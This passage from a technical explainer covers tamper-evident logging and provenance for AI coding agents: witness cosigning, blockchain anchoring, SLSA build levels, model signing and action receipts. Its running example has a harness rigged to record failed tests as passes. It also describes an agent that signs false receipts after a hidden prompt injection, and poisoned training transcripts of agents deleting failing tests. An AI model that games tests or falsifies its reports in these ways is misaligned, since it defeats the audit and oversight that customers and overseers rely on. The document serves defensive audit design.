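| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

In a 2023 message to Sigsum's mailing list, Möller calculated the smallest threshold that resists both attacks when the number of honest witnesses only just meets it. The threshold has to be more than two thirds of the witnesses, such as four of five, six of eight, or seven of ten. With fewer than four witnesses, all of them have to be honest and online.

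Simple majorities remain attractive because they tolerate more outages. On the same list, Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring eight cosignatures from a network of 15 small hardware devices called ArmoredWitnesses. Möller pointed out that an attacker who compromised the log and one device could split the view, with seven honest devices on each side. He still thought the policy was a reasonable starting point, because the easiest attack on the devices was probably through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one.

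These calculations therefore mean little if the witnesses aren't independent. Custodians around the world hold the 15 devices, but transparency.dev treats the network as backed by a single reputation, that of Google's TrustFabric team. The first production policy Sigsum published has a similar weakness. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the policy's three witnesses belong to separate companies with the same parent.

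The table also assumes that the operator planned the split from the start and showed each honest witness only one tree. In the example, nobody wanted to remove entry 3 until weeks later. If all five witnesses had cosigned R8 on the day of the run, the honest ones would refuse to cosign R8′, and under the three-of-five rule the operator would need three accomplices instead of one. Collecting every available cosignature is therefore worthwhile, even when three are enough for acceptance.

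Production witnesses are still scarce. In April 2026, Google was running development and staging witnesses but was preparing its production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness is fairly likely to encounter bugs. When Sigstore released Rekor's second version in 2025, it promised to integrate witnessing "soon".

A company could instead ask its customer and its auditor to run witnesses. The protocol is meant to handle large numbers of rarely active logs, which suits private agent logs. The witnesses would learn how quickly the log grows but wouldn't see its contents.

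### Timestamps and blockchain anchors

A trusted timestamp from the day of the run would rule out a root made weeks later, but an operator who prepared both trees that day could get both roots timestamped.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that signs each run in a DSSE envelope, gets a trusted timestamp and enters the run in a Merkle log, without using a blockchain.

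A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and jointly extend under shared rules. Anchoring a log means writing its root to such a ledger, where the customer and the auditor can look it up without contacting each other.

Both readers must know where to look. Some free services use Bitcoin only as a timestamping authority that nobody owns. They combine many users' hashes into a single transaction, which proves that each hash existed by a certain time. An operator could still submit both R8 and R8′ and later show each reader the matching proof.

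The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by giving each batch of events a numbered slot on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute a Merkle root Mₜ over the events in batch t and link it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

The recorder then sends Rₜ to a short program on the blockchain, which stores it with the batch number, the sender's account and the time. If the company submits two roots for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct. To check entry 3, the auditor recomputes the path from the entry to Rₜ, compares the result with the root stored on the blockchain, and verifies that each batch points to the one before it.

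### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding a layer to the one before. They edited, deleted and reordered events, and created forks, at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. Eight positions were spread through the log, and the other two were its final two events.

| Configuration | What it adds | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected | Median time per event |
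|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs |
| Schema | Structured events in CBOR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs |
| Chain | Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs |
| Merkle | A Merkle tree for every 100 events | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs |
| Full | Roots anchored on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs |

The 90% in the chain's row means that the chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash, the same weakness that makes truncation possible. A test of 100 positions, including the last, would have given 99%.

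The Merkle configuration caught changes to the final event because the finished batch included that event's hash. The test's 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so every event belonged to a finished batch. In a live log, the newest events are usually in an unfinished one. Detection also requires the batch's original hashes to survive, and a company that controls the machine could recompute them undetected unless it had already sent the root elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that their detection rates depend on what evidence the verifier has, and that detecting truncation after a compromise requires a copy on another machine.

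The fork test anchored the original log, recorded a diverging version with a second recorder, and compared its roots with the anchored ones. The roots differed for all ten forks, as a sound hash function guarantees. Without anchoring, the verifier had only one internally valid branch at a time and nothing to compare it with.

The test shows that an outside commitment can expose a fork, but not that the commitment has to be on a blockchain. The study leaves comparison with alternatives, such as timestamps or signed digests, to future work. A checkpoint stored by a witness, or a root recorded by the auditor, would have exposed the fork through the same mismatch.

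The plain log used 272 bytes per event, compared with 512 for the full system. In the full system, the slowest one percent of events took at least 30 milliseconds, because the recorder built and signed a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. This excludes sending the transaction, which a deployed system would do in the background.

The workloads were largely synthetic, with a program generating tool calls in eight categories, such as file edits and database queries, at frequencies based on public documentation. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. To estimate the cost of anchoring, they ran 100 transactions on a test network and converted the measured cost to dollars at assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a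 cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The researchers also planted failures in simulated incidents and tested how easily an investigator could find the relevant events. Text searches of the plain log returned 79 matches for safety-rule checks and 13 for delegated actions, with only one correct match in each case. A search of the structured records for safety-rule checks returned only the correct match. These gains came from storing the fields separately, so an ordinary editable database could provide them too. The researchers chose the queries themselves and compared their system with plain text rather than an established audit product.

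Completeness was an explicit non-goal, so the anchors offer no protection against a harness that discards the failed test.

### How long recent entries stay exposed

Until the recorder anchors a batch, the company can rewrite the events in it and anchor the rewritten version. Smaller batches shorten this period but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the costs for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

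| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on a layer-2 network | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $688.50 |

Real agents produce events at an uneven rate. If the company runs one eight-entry task a day, a batch of 100 isn't full until the thirteenth day. For the first twelve days, the company could delete the failed test, recompute the chain and leave no trace on the blockchain. The recorder should therefore also close batches on a fixed schedule, even if they aren't full.

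Anchoring can still fall behind schedule. The recorder keeps running when the blockchain is unavailable, so the exposed period lengthens until the connection returns. The company could also delay anchoring on purpose, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an outside party would have to watch for late anchors. Witnesses also leave recent records exposed, because they protect only the records in checkpoints they have already cosigned.

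### Choosing between witnesses, timestamps and a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain works when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a trusted intermediary in advance. They recommend it mainly for disputes between organisations, such as when one company's agent delegates a task to another's and each company blames the other for the damage. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. They think a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when two organisations have already agreed on an auditor.

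Their case is weakened because even strangers have to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. The operator publishes that information separately, for example in a signed document. A dishonest company could recreate the split view by giving the customer one account and the auditor another, each with an orderly series of anchors. To prevent this, the customer and auditor need to get the account from the same source. If that source is a contract between the companies, the contract could just as easily name five witnesses instead.

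A blockchain also keeps the root available if the log operator goes out of business, and an attacker can't replace that root just by bribing three organisations. But the blockchain doesn't preserve the entries or the proofs.

In the coding example, the company and the customer already have a business relationship, so they can agree on witnesses. A four-of-five rule would protect them better than a timestamp because witnesses, unlike a timestamping authority, refuse to sign a second history. If they can't find enough independent and reliable witnesses, anchoring on a layer-2 network is a cheap alternative, provided their contract names the account used for anchoring.

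### Who reads the entries

Witnesses check that the log only grows. Monitors read the entries and look for ones that should not be there, such as a certificate that a website's owner never requested.

A log operator can keep a monitor from seeing an entry without forking the log. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an operator that keeps sending a monitor an old checkpoint, or advances the monitor's checkpoint very slowly. Meanwhile, the attacker adds a malicious entry, and users accept it with a valid proof. The monitor finds the entry late or never, and there are no contradictory signatures to prove misconduct. The timestamps in witnesses' cosignatures help, because a monitor can reject a checkpoint whose cosignatures are more than, say, an hour old.

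Monitors may also need more cosignatures than other users, a problem the witness protocol does not resolve. If customers accept cosignatures from three of five witnesses but the monitor requires all five, every honest witness must have cosigned the monitor's tree. The operator then needs three dishonest witnesses to show customers a different tree.

Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, observe that anyone can run a monitor, but it must run continuously and keep copies of the logs. Most website owners who want monitoring therefore have reason to use a service that sends them alerts, but they must trust it not to miss any. Dahlberg and Pulls propose an extension that would let owners verify the alerts they receive.

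Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service between February 2024 and August 2025. Although Cloudflare operates certificate logs and offers monitoring to its customers, it learned of the certificates from outsiders. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes the company as saying "We failed three times". Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and it had not set up enough filtering to identify the important alerts. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the certificates. Public logging allowed outsiders to find them, but nobody alerted the company until about a year and a half after the first was issued.

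Many more website owners now receive alerts. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* reports that more than 650,000 customer domains have the service switched on. It also explains that the alerts can be noisy because Cloudflare regularly renews its customers' certificates and each renewal appears in the logs. An owner alerted to every routine renewal may overlook an alert that matters.

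There is less evidence of monitoring for package logs. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with Sigstore users, eight of whom used Rekor. The participants said very little about witnessing or monitoring. They may have monitored without mentioning it, but the study gives no reason to assume that software teams routinely search the log for misuse of their identities. Sigstore does have a monitoring program, and the Open Source Security Foundation paid for an update that lets it read the new version of Rekor.

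A monitor can also find only what is in the log. *GO-2026-6180*, an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Go's tools that let a malicious package server and checksum database together deliver code that nobody could detect by examining the log. Go's developers have fixed the flaw, but monitoring still depends on users' software rejecting anything the log doesn't contain.

It is less clear who would monitor a private agent log. A website owner knows which certificates it requested and has a motive to check for others, because it suffers if someone else obtains one for its site. With an agent log, the company knows what the agent did but may have something to hide. The customer has a motive to check but usually can't read the entries, and if the log contains only hashes, neither can anyone else without the company's help. The company's security team could catch a rogue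 employee or a stolen key, but it answers to the management that might want entry 3 removed.

The monitor would have to look for missing entries as well as suspicious ones. It could search for gaps in the session numbers, two statements about the same commit, or commits in the repository with no recorded session. The most plausible monitor is an outside auditor, paid by the customer and entitled by contract to read the records. As future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a financial incentive in which the recorder's owner deposits money that anyone who proves fraud can claim. That might encourage people to look for forks, but it would not reward anyone for noticing a failed test that the harness never recorded, because the log would contain no proof of fraud.

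## Proving how the agent's software and model were built with SLSA provenance

Even if the hash chain, the company's signature, the inclusion proof and the witnesses' cosignatures all verify, the auditor still doesn't know what program wrote the log. The company's signed statement identified the harness only by a hash, `c07d5e...`, which could belong to any code. One extra line could make the harness record exit code 0 for every failed test, which would hide the failures without anyone having to delete entry 3 later.

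Provenance is a signed record of where and how a file was built, and from what inputs. It can tie `c07d5e...` to a particular version of the source code, which the auditor can read to see how the harness records test results. Showing that the company ran this file requires hardware attestation, a processor's signed statement about the code loaded on it.

SLSA (pronounced "salsa", short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades provenance records. Version 1.2 has two tracks. The Build track covers how a build platform turned source code into a release, and the Source track covers how the source code was created. SLSA recommends in-toto statements for its records, and it specifies what a claim about a build must contain and what the platform must do to reach a given level.

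### The Build levels

Many projects build their releases on a shared platform such as GitHub Actions, which runs builds for code hosted on GitHub. In SLSA's model, a customer starts a build by supplying parameters, such as a repository and a version. The platform's control plane, which customers can't alter, fetches the inputs, sets up an environment and starts the build. The customer's commands then run in that environment and produce the release. At level 2 and above, the control plane also issues the provenance.

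SLSA's *Build* defines four levels. In the example, they would affect somebody who wants to ship a dishonest harness as follows:

| Level | What it requires | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | Provenance that names the builder, the process and the main inputs; it may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the repository | Anyone can write false provenance |
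| L2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance | Replacing the harness after the build | Interfering with the build while it runs |
| L3 | A platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own commands | Interference from another build; theft of the signing secrets by a build step | Bad source code, bad dependencies, a dishonest platform owner |

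Suppose an engineer wants the harness to record failures as passes without the change appearing in the repository. At L1, he can build the altered harness on his laptop and write provenance that names the official commit. At L2, the platform signs the provenance, so he has to interfere with a real build, for example by running a second build that leaves an altered file in a shared cache for the release build to pick up. According to SLSA, such an attack may be easy at this level, but having to carry one out should deter people who could lose their jobs over it. L3 blocks such attacks, so the engineer has to put his change in the source, the build script or the declared parameters, where other people can find it.

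Even at L3, a build may download more files as it runs, and SLSA requires only a best effort to list them. If the build script fetches a logging library from the company's file server, the provenance may omit it, and the auditor would learn of the download only by reading the script. The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required a complete list of dependencies and barred undeclared ones. The current version keeps these requirements as ideas for the future.

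SLSA levels aren't transitive, so a harness built at L3 can contain a library with no provenance. SLSA is designed this way so that projects can improve without waiting for all their dependencies to reach the same level. An auditor therefore has to check separately any library that handles the log.

Ownership of the build platform also matters, because SLSA explicitly doesn't address organisations that set out to produce malicious software. If the company in the example runs its own platform, L3 protects the harness against a rogue engineer, but the managers who might want entry 3 removed also run the control plane. A build on an outside platform gives better protection against tampering by them. The company could weaken that protection by running the builds on its own machine attached to the platform, because SLSA's requirements then extend to that machine if it supplies any of the provenance.

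### The Source levels

A Build L3 platform will build a harness that falsifies test results if the source code is written that way. The Source track, which returned to SLSA in version 1.2, therefore grades how well an organization controls changes to its code.

| Level | What it requires | What it would do about the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The code is in a version control system | Identify the exact version that contains the line |
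| L2 | The system keeps the full history and issues provenance for each new version | Stop somebody from rewriting the history to hide who added the line |
| L3 | The system continuously enforces the owner's technical rules on protected branches | Stop an administrator from suspending a required test for an hour |
| L4 | Two trusted people review every change to a protected branch | Stop one engineer from adding the line alone |

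According to SLSA's *Source*, L4 makes it more likely that the code reflects the organisation's intent. This helps against a rogue employee, but if the organisation wants the harness to hide failures, two employees can approve the code that does it and the repository will still qualify for L4. The owner also defines the expected process, so a source attestation shows only that the company followed its own rules, and an outsider still has to read the code to learn what it does.

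SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed. If the company's agent changes part of its own harness and nobody reviews the change, the change doesn't meet that definition, even though the version control system stores it like any other commit.

### A provenance statement, field by field

For version 2.4 of the harness, the build platform might sign this statement, wrapped in a DSSE envelope:

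```
{
  "_type": "<URI for version 1 of the in-toto statement>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "harness-2.4.tar.gz",
    "digest": {"sha256": "c07d5e..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "<URI for version 1 of SLSA provenance>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<URI for the platform's workflow builds>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "code.example.com/agents/harness",
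        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.4",
        "workflow": "release.yml",
        "options": {"recordFailures": true}
      },
      "internalParameters": {"machineImage": "linux-2026-09"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "code.example.com/agents/harness",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "5b80e2..."}
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "<URI for the hosted builder>"}
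    }
  }
}
```

The field names come from the SLSA schema. The subject is the finished file, and its hash matches the one in the company's statement about the agent's session. A verifier uses the build type to interpret the parameters, because `ref` might mean something else on another platform.

The person or program that started the build supplies the external parameters. These need the closest attention because a dishonest engineer would control them. Here they include an option that makes the harness record failed commands. The internal parameters are the platform's own settings, which mostly help with debugging. The resolved dependencies list what the platform fetched. The repository's owner could move the tag `v2.4` to another commit, so only the commit hash `5b80e2...` identifies the exact source.

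Trust in the rest of the provenance depends on the builder's identity. *package v1*, the documentation of a Go library for these records, explains that the accuracy and completeness of the build definition follow from that identity. The text of an older version of the SLSA format reads "there is no option but to trust the builder". A SLSA level therefore applies to the build platform. The provenance statement has no field where a project could award itself L3, so the auditor has to learn from another source which level the builder meets.

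### Checking the harness against expectations

With the release file and the statement in hand, the auditor makes these checks:

1. She hashes `harness-2.4.tar.gz` and confirms that the result is the subject's hash, `c07d5e...`.
2. She verifies the envelope's signature, using a key or identity that she already associates with this builder.
3. She confirms that the builder is on her list, at L3 or whatever level she requires.
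4. She confirms that the build type is one she understands, and that the repository, tag and workflow are the ones she expects.
5. She compares the other external parameters with the values she expects, and rejects any she doesn't recognise.

The last step is stricter than the usual in-toto rule of ignoring unfamiliar fields, because an unknown parameter might change what the build produces.

The signature check alone would accept almost anything. Anyone can open an account on a public build platform, build a malicious program there and receive provenance with a genuine signature. All four of these releases would pass the first two checks:

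| Release with a valid signature | What the provenance records | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the harness altered in an engineer's personal repository | The personal repository | Expected source |
| The official code built from an experimental branch | `refs/heads/experiment` | Expected tag |
| The official code built with failure recording switched off | `"recordFailures": false` | Expected parameters |
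| A harness built on the company's own test platform | The test platform | Trusted builder |

In each case the provenance is truthful, but it helps only a reader who already knew what it should contain. For an agent's harness, the company and its customer could write the expected repository, workflow, builder and options into their contract. Public package registries have no such contract, so some tools infer the expected values from earlier releases.

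*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how well this works on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. An optional setting in pnpm, a tool that installs npm packages, refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier one. The setting ranks releases from a trusted publisher (an automated workflow the project has registered with npm) highest, then releases with provenance alone, then releases with neither.

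The setting blocked 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages at their latest version. One harmless release caused 14 of these failures. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the semver package. The setting also had little to compare in most real attacks, because only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of npm malware had earlier evidence. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence with the access they already had. The setting compares the kind of evidence and doesn't check which repository the provenance names.

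Comparing exact identities can instead raise too many alerts. A rule that compared each signer's full identity with those previously recorded raised an alert for 75.8% of packages that had at least two releases signed with short-lived Sigstore certificates. The main cause was that the certificates include the Git branch or tag, which often changes with each release. An auditor of the harness should therefore require an exact match for the repository and workflow, but accept any release tag that follows the agreed pattern.

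### Verification summaries

The customer may not be able to make these checks. The harness's repository may be private, and reading its source attestations, build provenance and vulnerability scans takes time and skill. SLSA defines the verification summary attestation (VSA) for this situation. A verifier examines the evidence, applies a policy, and signs a short statement that gives the artifact's hash, the policy, the verdict and the levels the artifact met. The customer's installer then checks the signature on that statement instead of examining all the evidence.

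In the example, the outside auditor could act as the verifier. She would see the private repository under a confidentiality agreement, and the customer would see only her conclusion that `c07d5e...` was built from reviewed code by an L3 builder.

The customer now trusts the verifier's judgement as well as the builder. The installer must require a particular verifier and policy, since otherwise the company could hire a lenient verifier and obtain a genuine pass. A summary also reflects only what the verifier knew when she signed it. If someone discovers a week later that an intruder tampered with the build, the old summary still has a valid signature and records a pass, so the verifier needs a way to warn those who relied on it.

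### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Attackers have repeatedly made legitimate build platforms produce malware and sign truthful provenance for it. An early example is Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition that attackers compromised in December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious releases. In the first, the attackers poisoned a cache used by the project's GitHub Actions build, and the project's normal workflow then built and published the malware. In the second, they uploaded releases directly with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

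The workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them, according to William Woodruff, who analysed the attack. Socket, a security company, reports that Woodruff was correcting the project's maintainer, Glenn Jocher, who had said the attack "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". The attestations considerably narrowed the investigators' search. They showed that the first releases came through the official workflow, so the malicious code had to be either in the repository or added during the build. The second round differed from the first in having no attestations and no matching activity in the repository.

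A larger attack hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within about six minutes. They stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and private keys from the machines that installed them, and used what they found to infect further packages. The attack had three steps:

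1. The attacker proposed a change from their own copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the real project's privileges, although nobody had accepted the change.
2. That code put poisoned packages in a cache that the release workflow later restored.
3. The poisoned code, now running inside the release workflow, searched the build process's memory for its identity token and used the token to publish to npm.

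The attacker never modified the release workflow. According to SLSA (2026), the provenance correctly named the builder, repository, workflow and branch. The packages would therefore have met the expectations listed in the previous checks, and a verifier asked for a summary that evening would have had good reason to sign a pass.

Several reports described the packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The SLSA project disputes this because npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2 and the attack broke three L3 rules. Those rules forbid a build from poisoning another build's cache, influencing another build's environment or reaching the platform's secrets. The project has an interest in defending its levels, but its argument fits the facts, since the attack as carried out needed the shared cache. On GitHub, projects can currently reach L3 by calling a shared, reusable workflow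 instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

Both workflow runs that published the malware failed, a clue that the provenance didn't contain. A test step had caught a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the malware. SLSA suggests that an alert on packages published during failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. The advisory identifies the two runs but doesn't say whether investigators found them through the provenance.

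Three weeks later, attackers compromised 32 packages that Red Hat maintained for the web interface of its Hybrid Cloud Console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious code editor extension that compromised a GitHub account. The attackers used the account to push unauthorised commits. Red Hat found no released product that contained the affected versions.

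Red Hat's report doesn't mention provenance, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that the packages carried valid SLSA provenance, and that it was accurate because the project's pipeline had built them. The attackers had avoided code review by pushing orphan commits, which have no link to the project's earlier history. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* says the packages were published in two short bursts on 1 June.

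The three attacks call for different defences:

| Check | Ultralytics, first round | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Accepts the malware | Accepts the malware | Accepts the malware |
| Expected repository and workflow | Accepts it | Accepts it | Probably accepts it, unless the verifier also looks for the commit on the main branch |
| L3 build platform | Would probably have blocked the poisoned cache | Would have blocked the poisoned cache | No help; the platform builds what it receives |
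| Enforced two-person review of source | No help; the malware wasn't in the source | No help | Would have exposed the unreviewed commits |
| Independent rebuild from the official source | Produces a different file | Produces a different file | Depends on whether the rebuilder starts from the malicious commit |

Provenance is better suited to the simpler problem of stolen upload credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers obtained an access token and published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that many AI applications use to call language models. Users downloaded the releases more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. If its earlier releases had come with attestations from a regular workflow, an installer could have noticed that the malicious ones lacked them.

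An intruder could use the method from the TanStack case to alter the harness, adding the line that turns failures into passes, and the resulting file would have provenance naming the right repository, tag and options. Rebuilding is the most direct defence. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give the same bytes, the auditor can build commit `5b80e2...` on her own machine and see whether she gets `c07d5e...`. Her machine must not share anything that could have compromised the original build, such as its cache or pipeline software. The company also has to give her the source. Many owners of closed software would refuse to do that, which is partly why SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds.

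### How many packages carry provenance

Adoption is growing but uneven. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads that year included an attestation. More than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishers, which accounted for more than 20% of file uploads.

Santos-Grueiro counted packages instead of uploads and found a higher share. In his samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had provenance on at least one release. These figures overstate normal practice because the samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and frequent publishers are more likely to have automated their releases. Rates were much lower on other registries, where 5.9% of sampled releases on RubyGems and 0.1% on Maven Central, the main Java registry, had Sigstore-style signatures.

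Fewer people appear to check provenance than publish it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's optional policy of refusing weaker evidence. That count doesn't show how many projects compare the provenance with an expected source.

### Signing a model

The harness determines what the log contains, but the model generates the commands. If somebody replaced the model with one more inclined to skip failing tests, the harness could record every action accurately and the auditor would still misjudge why the model took them.

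A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may fill dozens of large files. To sign a model, its publisher hashes every file, lists the names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest should also cover the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text to numbers for the model, because a change to either can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation maintains a tool for signing models this way.

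The signature shows that these are the files the publisher released, but not how the publisher trained them. Converting the weights to a smaller number format to save memory changes every hash, so the signature no longer applies. Whoever converts the weights has to sign a new manifest and record which original the converted version came from.

Often the company has no weights to hash because its coding agent calls a model over the internet. The harness can then log only the name and version that the provider returned. The provider could serve different weights under the same name, and the company couldn't detect the change from its log.

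### Recording how a model was trained

SLSA's definition of an artifact covers any fixed block of data, so the same provenance format can describe a training run. Suppose the company fine-tuned an existing model on examples of its own code. The fields would correspond like this:

| Field | Harness release | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the release file | Hashes of the weight files |
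| Build type | A hosted workflow build | A fine-tuning run |
| External parameters | Repository, tag, workflow, options | Learning rate, number of steps, random seed |
| Resolved dependencies | Source commit and libraries | Original model, training data and training code |
| Builder | The hosted build platform | The service that runs the training jobs |

Each input needs its own record. A dataset is usually made by collecting, filtering and deduplicating text, and a hash of the finished version doesn't show what the filter removed. The original model may have no provenance, and the fine-tuned model could still earn L3 because an artifact's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs.

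The company can commit to its training data without disclosing it by publishing a hash of the data. If it arranges the documents in a Merkle tree, it can later prove that a particular document was in the declared dataset. Proving that it trained on nothing else is harder. Somebody could add a thousand transcripts of agents deleting failing tests to the training data, leave them out of the provenance, and sign a statement in which every listed hash is correct.

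Two inventory formats, CycloneDX's ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials) and the AI profile of SPDX, list a model's datasets, frameworks and configuration in more detail. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes kBs-aibom, a system that generates ML-BOMs from running services and training jobs. It marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved and attaches a pointer to the evidence. This helps an auditor distinguish a company's claim that it used a dataset from a claim that the training job opened a particular file, which differ in strength. However, a system that monitors a training job can detect only activity in the places it monitors.

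### Why a training record depends more on the builder's word

An auditor who doubts the provenance of the harness can rebuild it to check. This is harder with a large model, because repeating the training could take thousands of processors for months, and even a faithful repetition usually won't produce the same file.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training adds up a huge number of such values on many processors at once, and the order can depend on which processor finishes first. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so tiny differences accumulate. Changing even the last digit of a single weight completely changes the file's hash.

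Engineers can force training operations to run in a fixed order, which usually slows training but may make a small fine-tuning job exactly repeatable on identical hardware. Otherwise, an auditor who repeats the training would expect a different hash even if all of the provenance were true, so a mismatch isn't evidence that the provenance is false. If she rebuilds a reproducible harness and gets a different hash, however, somebody has to explain the discrepancy.

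She can still check part of a run. Suppose the company saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, dividing the training into 100 stretches, and enters the hash of each copy in a transparency log as it goes. After the run, the auditor picks ten stretches at random. She repeats each from its starting copy, with the declared data, and checks whether she ends up close to the next saved copy. If the company used undeclared transcripts in five of the stretches, the chance that her selection includes at least one of them is

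1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 42%.

She would need to repeat about 45 stretches to raise that chance to 95%. She also has to decide how much difference to allow between her results and the company's. If she allows very little, ordinary rounding will make an honest company look guilty, but if she allows more, a small amount of undeclared data may go undetected. For most of the run, she still has only the signature of whoever operated the training service. For a large AI developer, that is usually the developer itself.

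## Choosing a format and a signer for agent action receipts

An action receipt is a signed record of one agent action, and its value depends on who signed it. A signature is strong evidence against the signer but much weaker evidence in the signer's favour. If the company signs a receipt for the failed test at step 3, it will have trouble denying the failure later, but if it signs one for a pass, the customer still has to trust the company that the test passed.

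Four parties could hold the signing key: the agent, the platform that runs it, a gateway that its calls must pass through, or the service that receives the action.

### A key the agent can use

Language models don't compute signatures, so in practice an agent's key is one that its process can use. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys seven receipt systems before proposing another. In one of the seven, the Agent Passport System, agents sign the receipts for their own actions.

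If a company gives each agent its own key, neither outsiders nor other agents can sign in that agent's name. But an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page can still sign a receipt for a test it never ran, or sign nothing at all. The operator runs the agent's process, so it can usually access the key too.

### A key held by the platform

If the harness or a separate signing service holds the key, the agent can't sign a receipt for a pass that the harness never recorded, but the company that owns the platform still can.

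Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, proposes a detailed format for such receipts. A capsule is a JSON record of one action. The producer, which could be the harness, fills in the record and computes its identifier:

capsule ID = SHA-256(canonical JSON of the record without its ID)

The producer then signs the identifier's 32 bytes. Other parties can sign the same identifier, which doesn't change when the company replaces a key. Each signature comes with its own public key, so the auditor needs another source to learn which keys belong to the company. Someone can make the capsule public by registering its identifier with a SCITT transparency service in a separate signed statement.

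Capsules distinguish an attempt from a result. If the harness sends the push and the connection drops, it may record the effect as "dispatched". To record it as "confirmed", it must include a hash of the response it received. This stops an honest harness from recording an unanswered push as confirmed, but a dishonest one can hash an invented response. Mih also acknowledges that an attacker who forges the response can cause an honest producer to confirm an effect that never happened.

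A reader could misunderstand the capsule for step 3. The test command ran and the harness saw its output, so the capsule could truthfully contain "executed" and "confirmed". The reader could see the failure only by checking the output that the hash refers to.

A capsule can name an earlier capsule as its parent, and the identifier covers that link. But the link is optional, so if the company issues eight unlinked capsules, it can discard the one for step 3 without leaving a gap. The draft registers three kinds of link, for confirming an outcome, superseding a decision and opening a new configuration period, but none that simply means "comes after". A company could add its own value for that, since verifiers must not reject a capsule for using an unregistered value.

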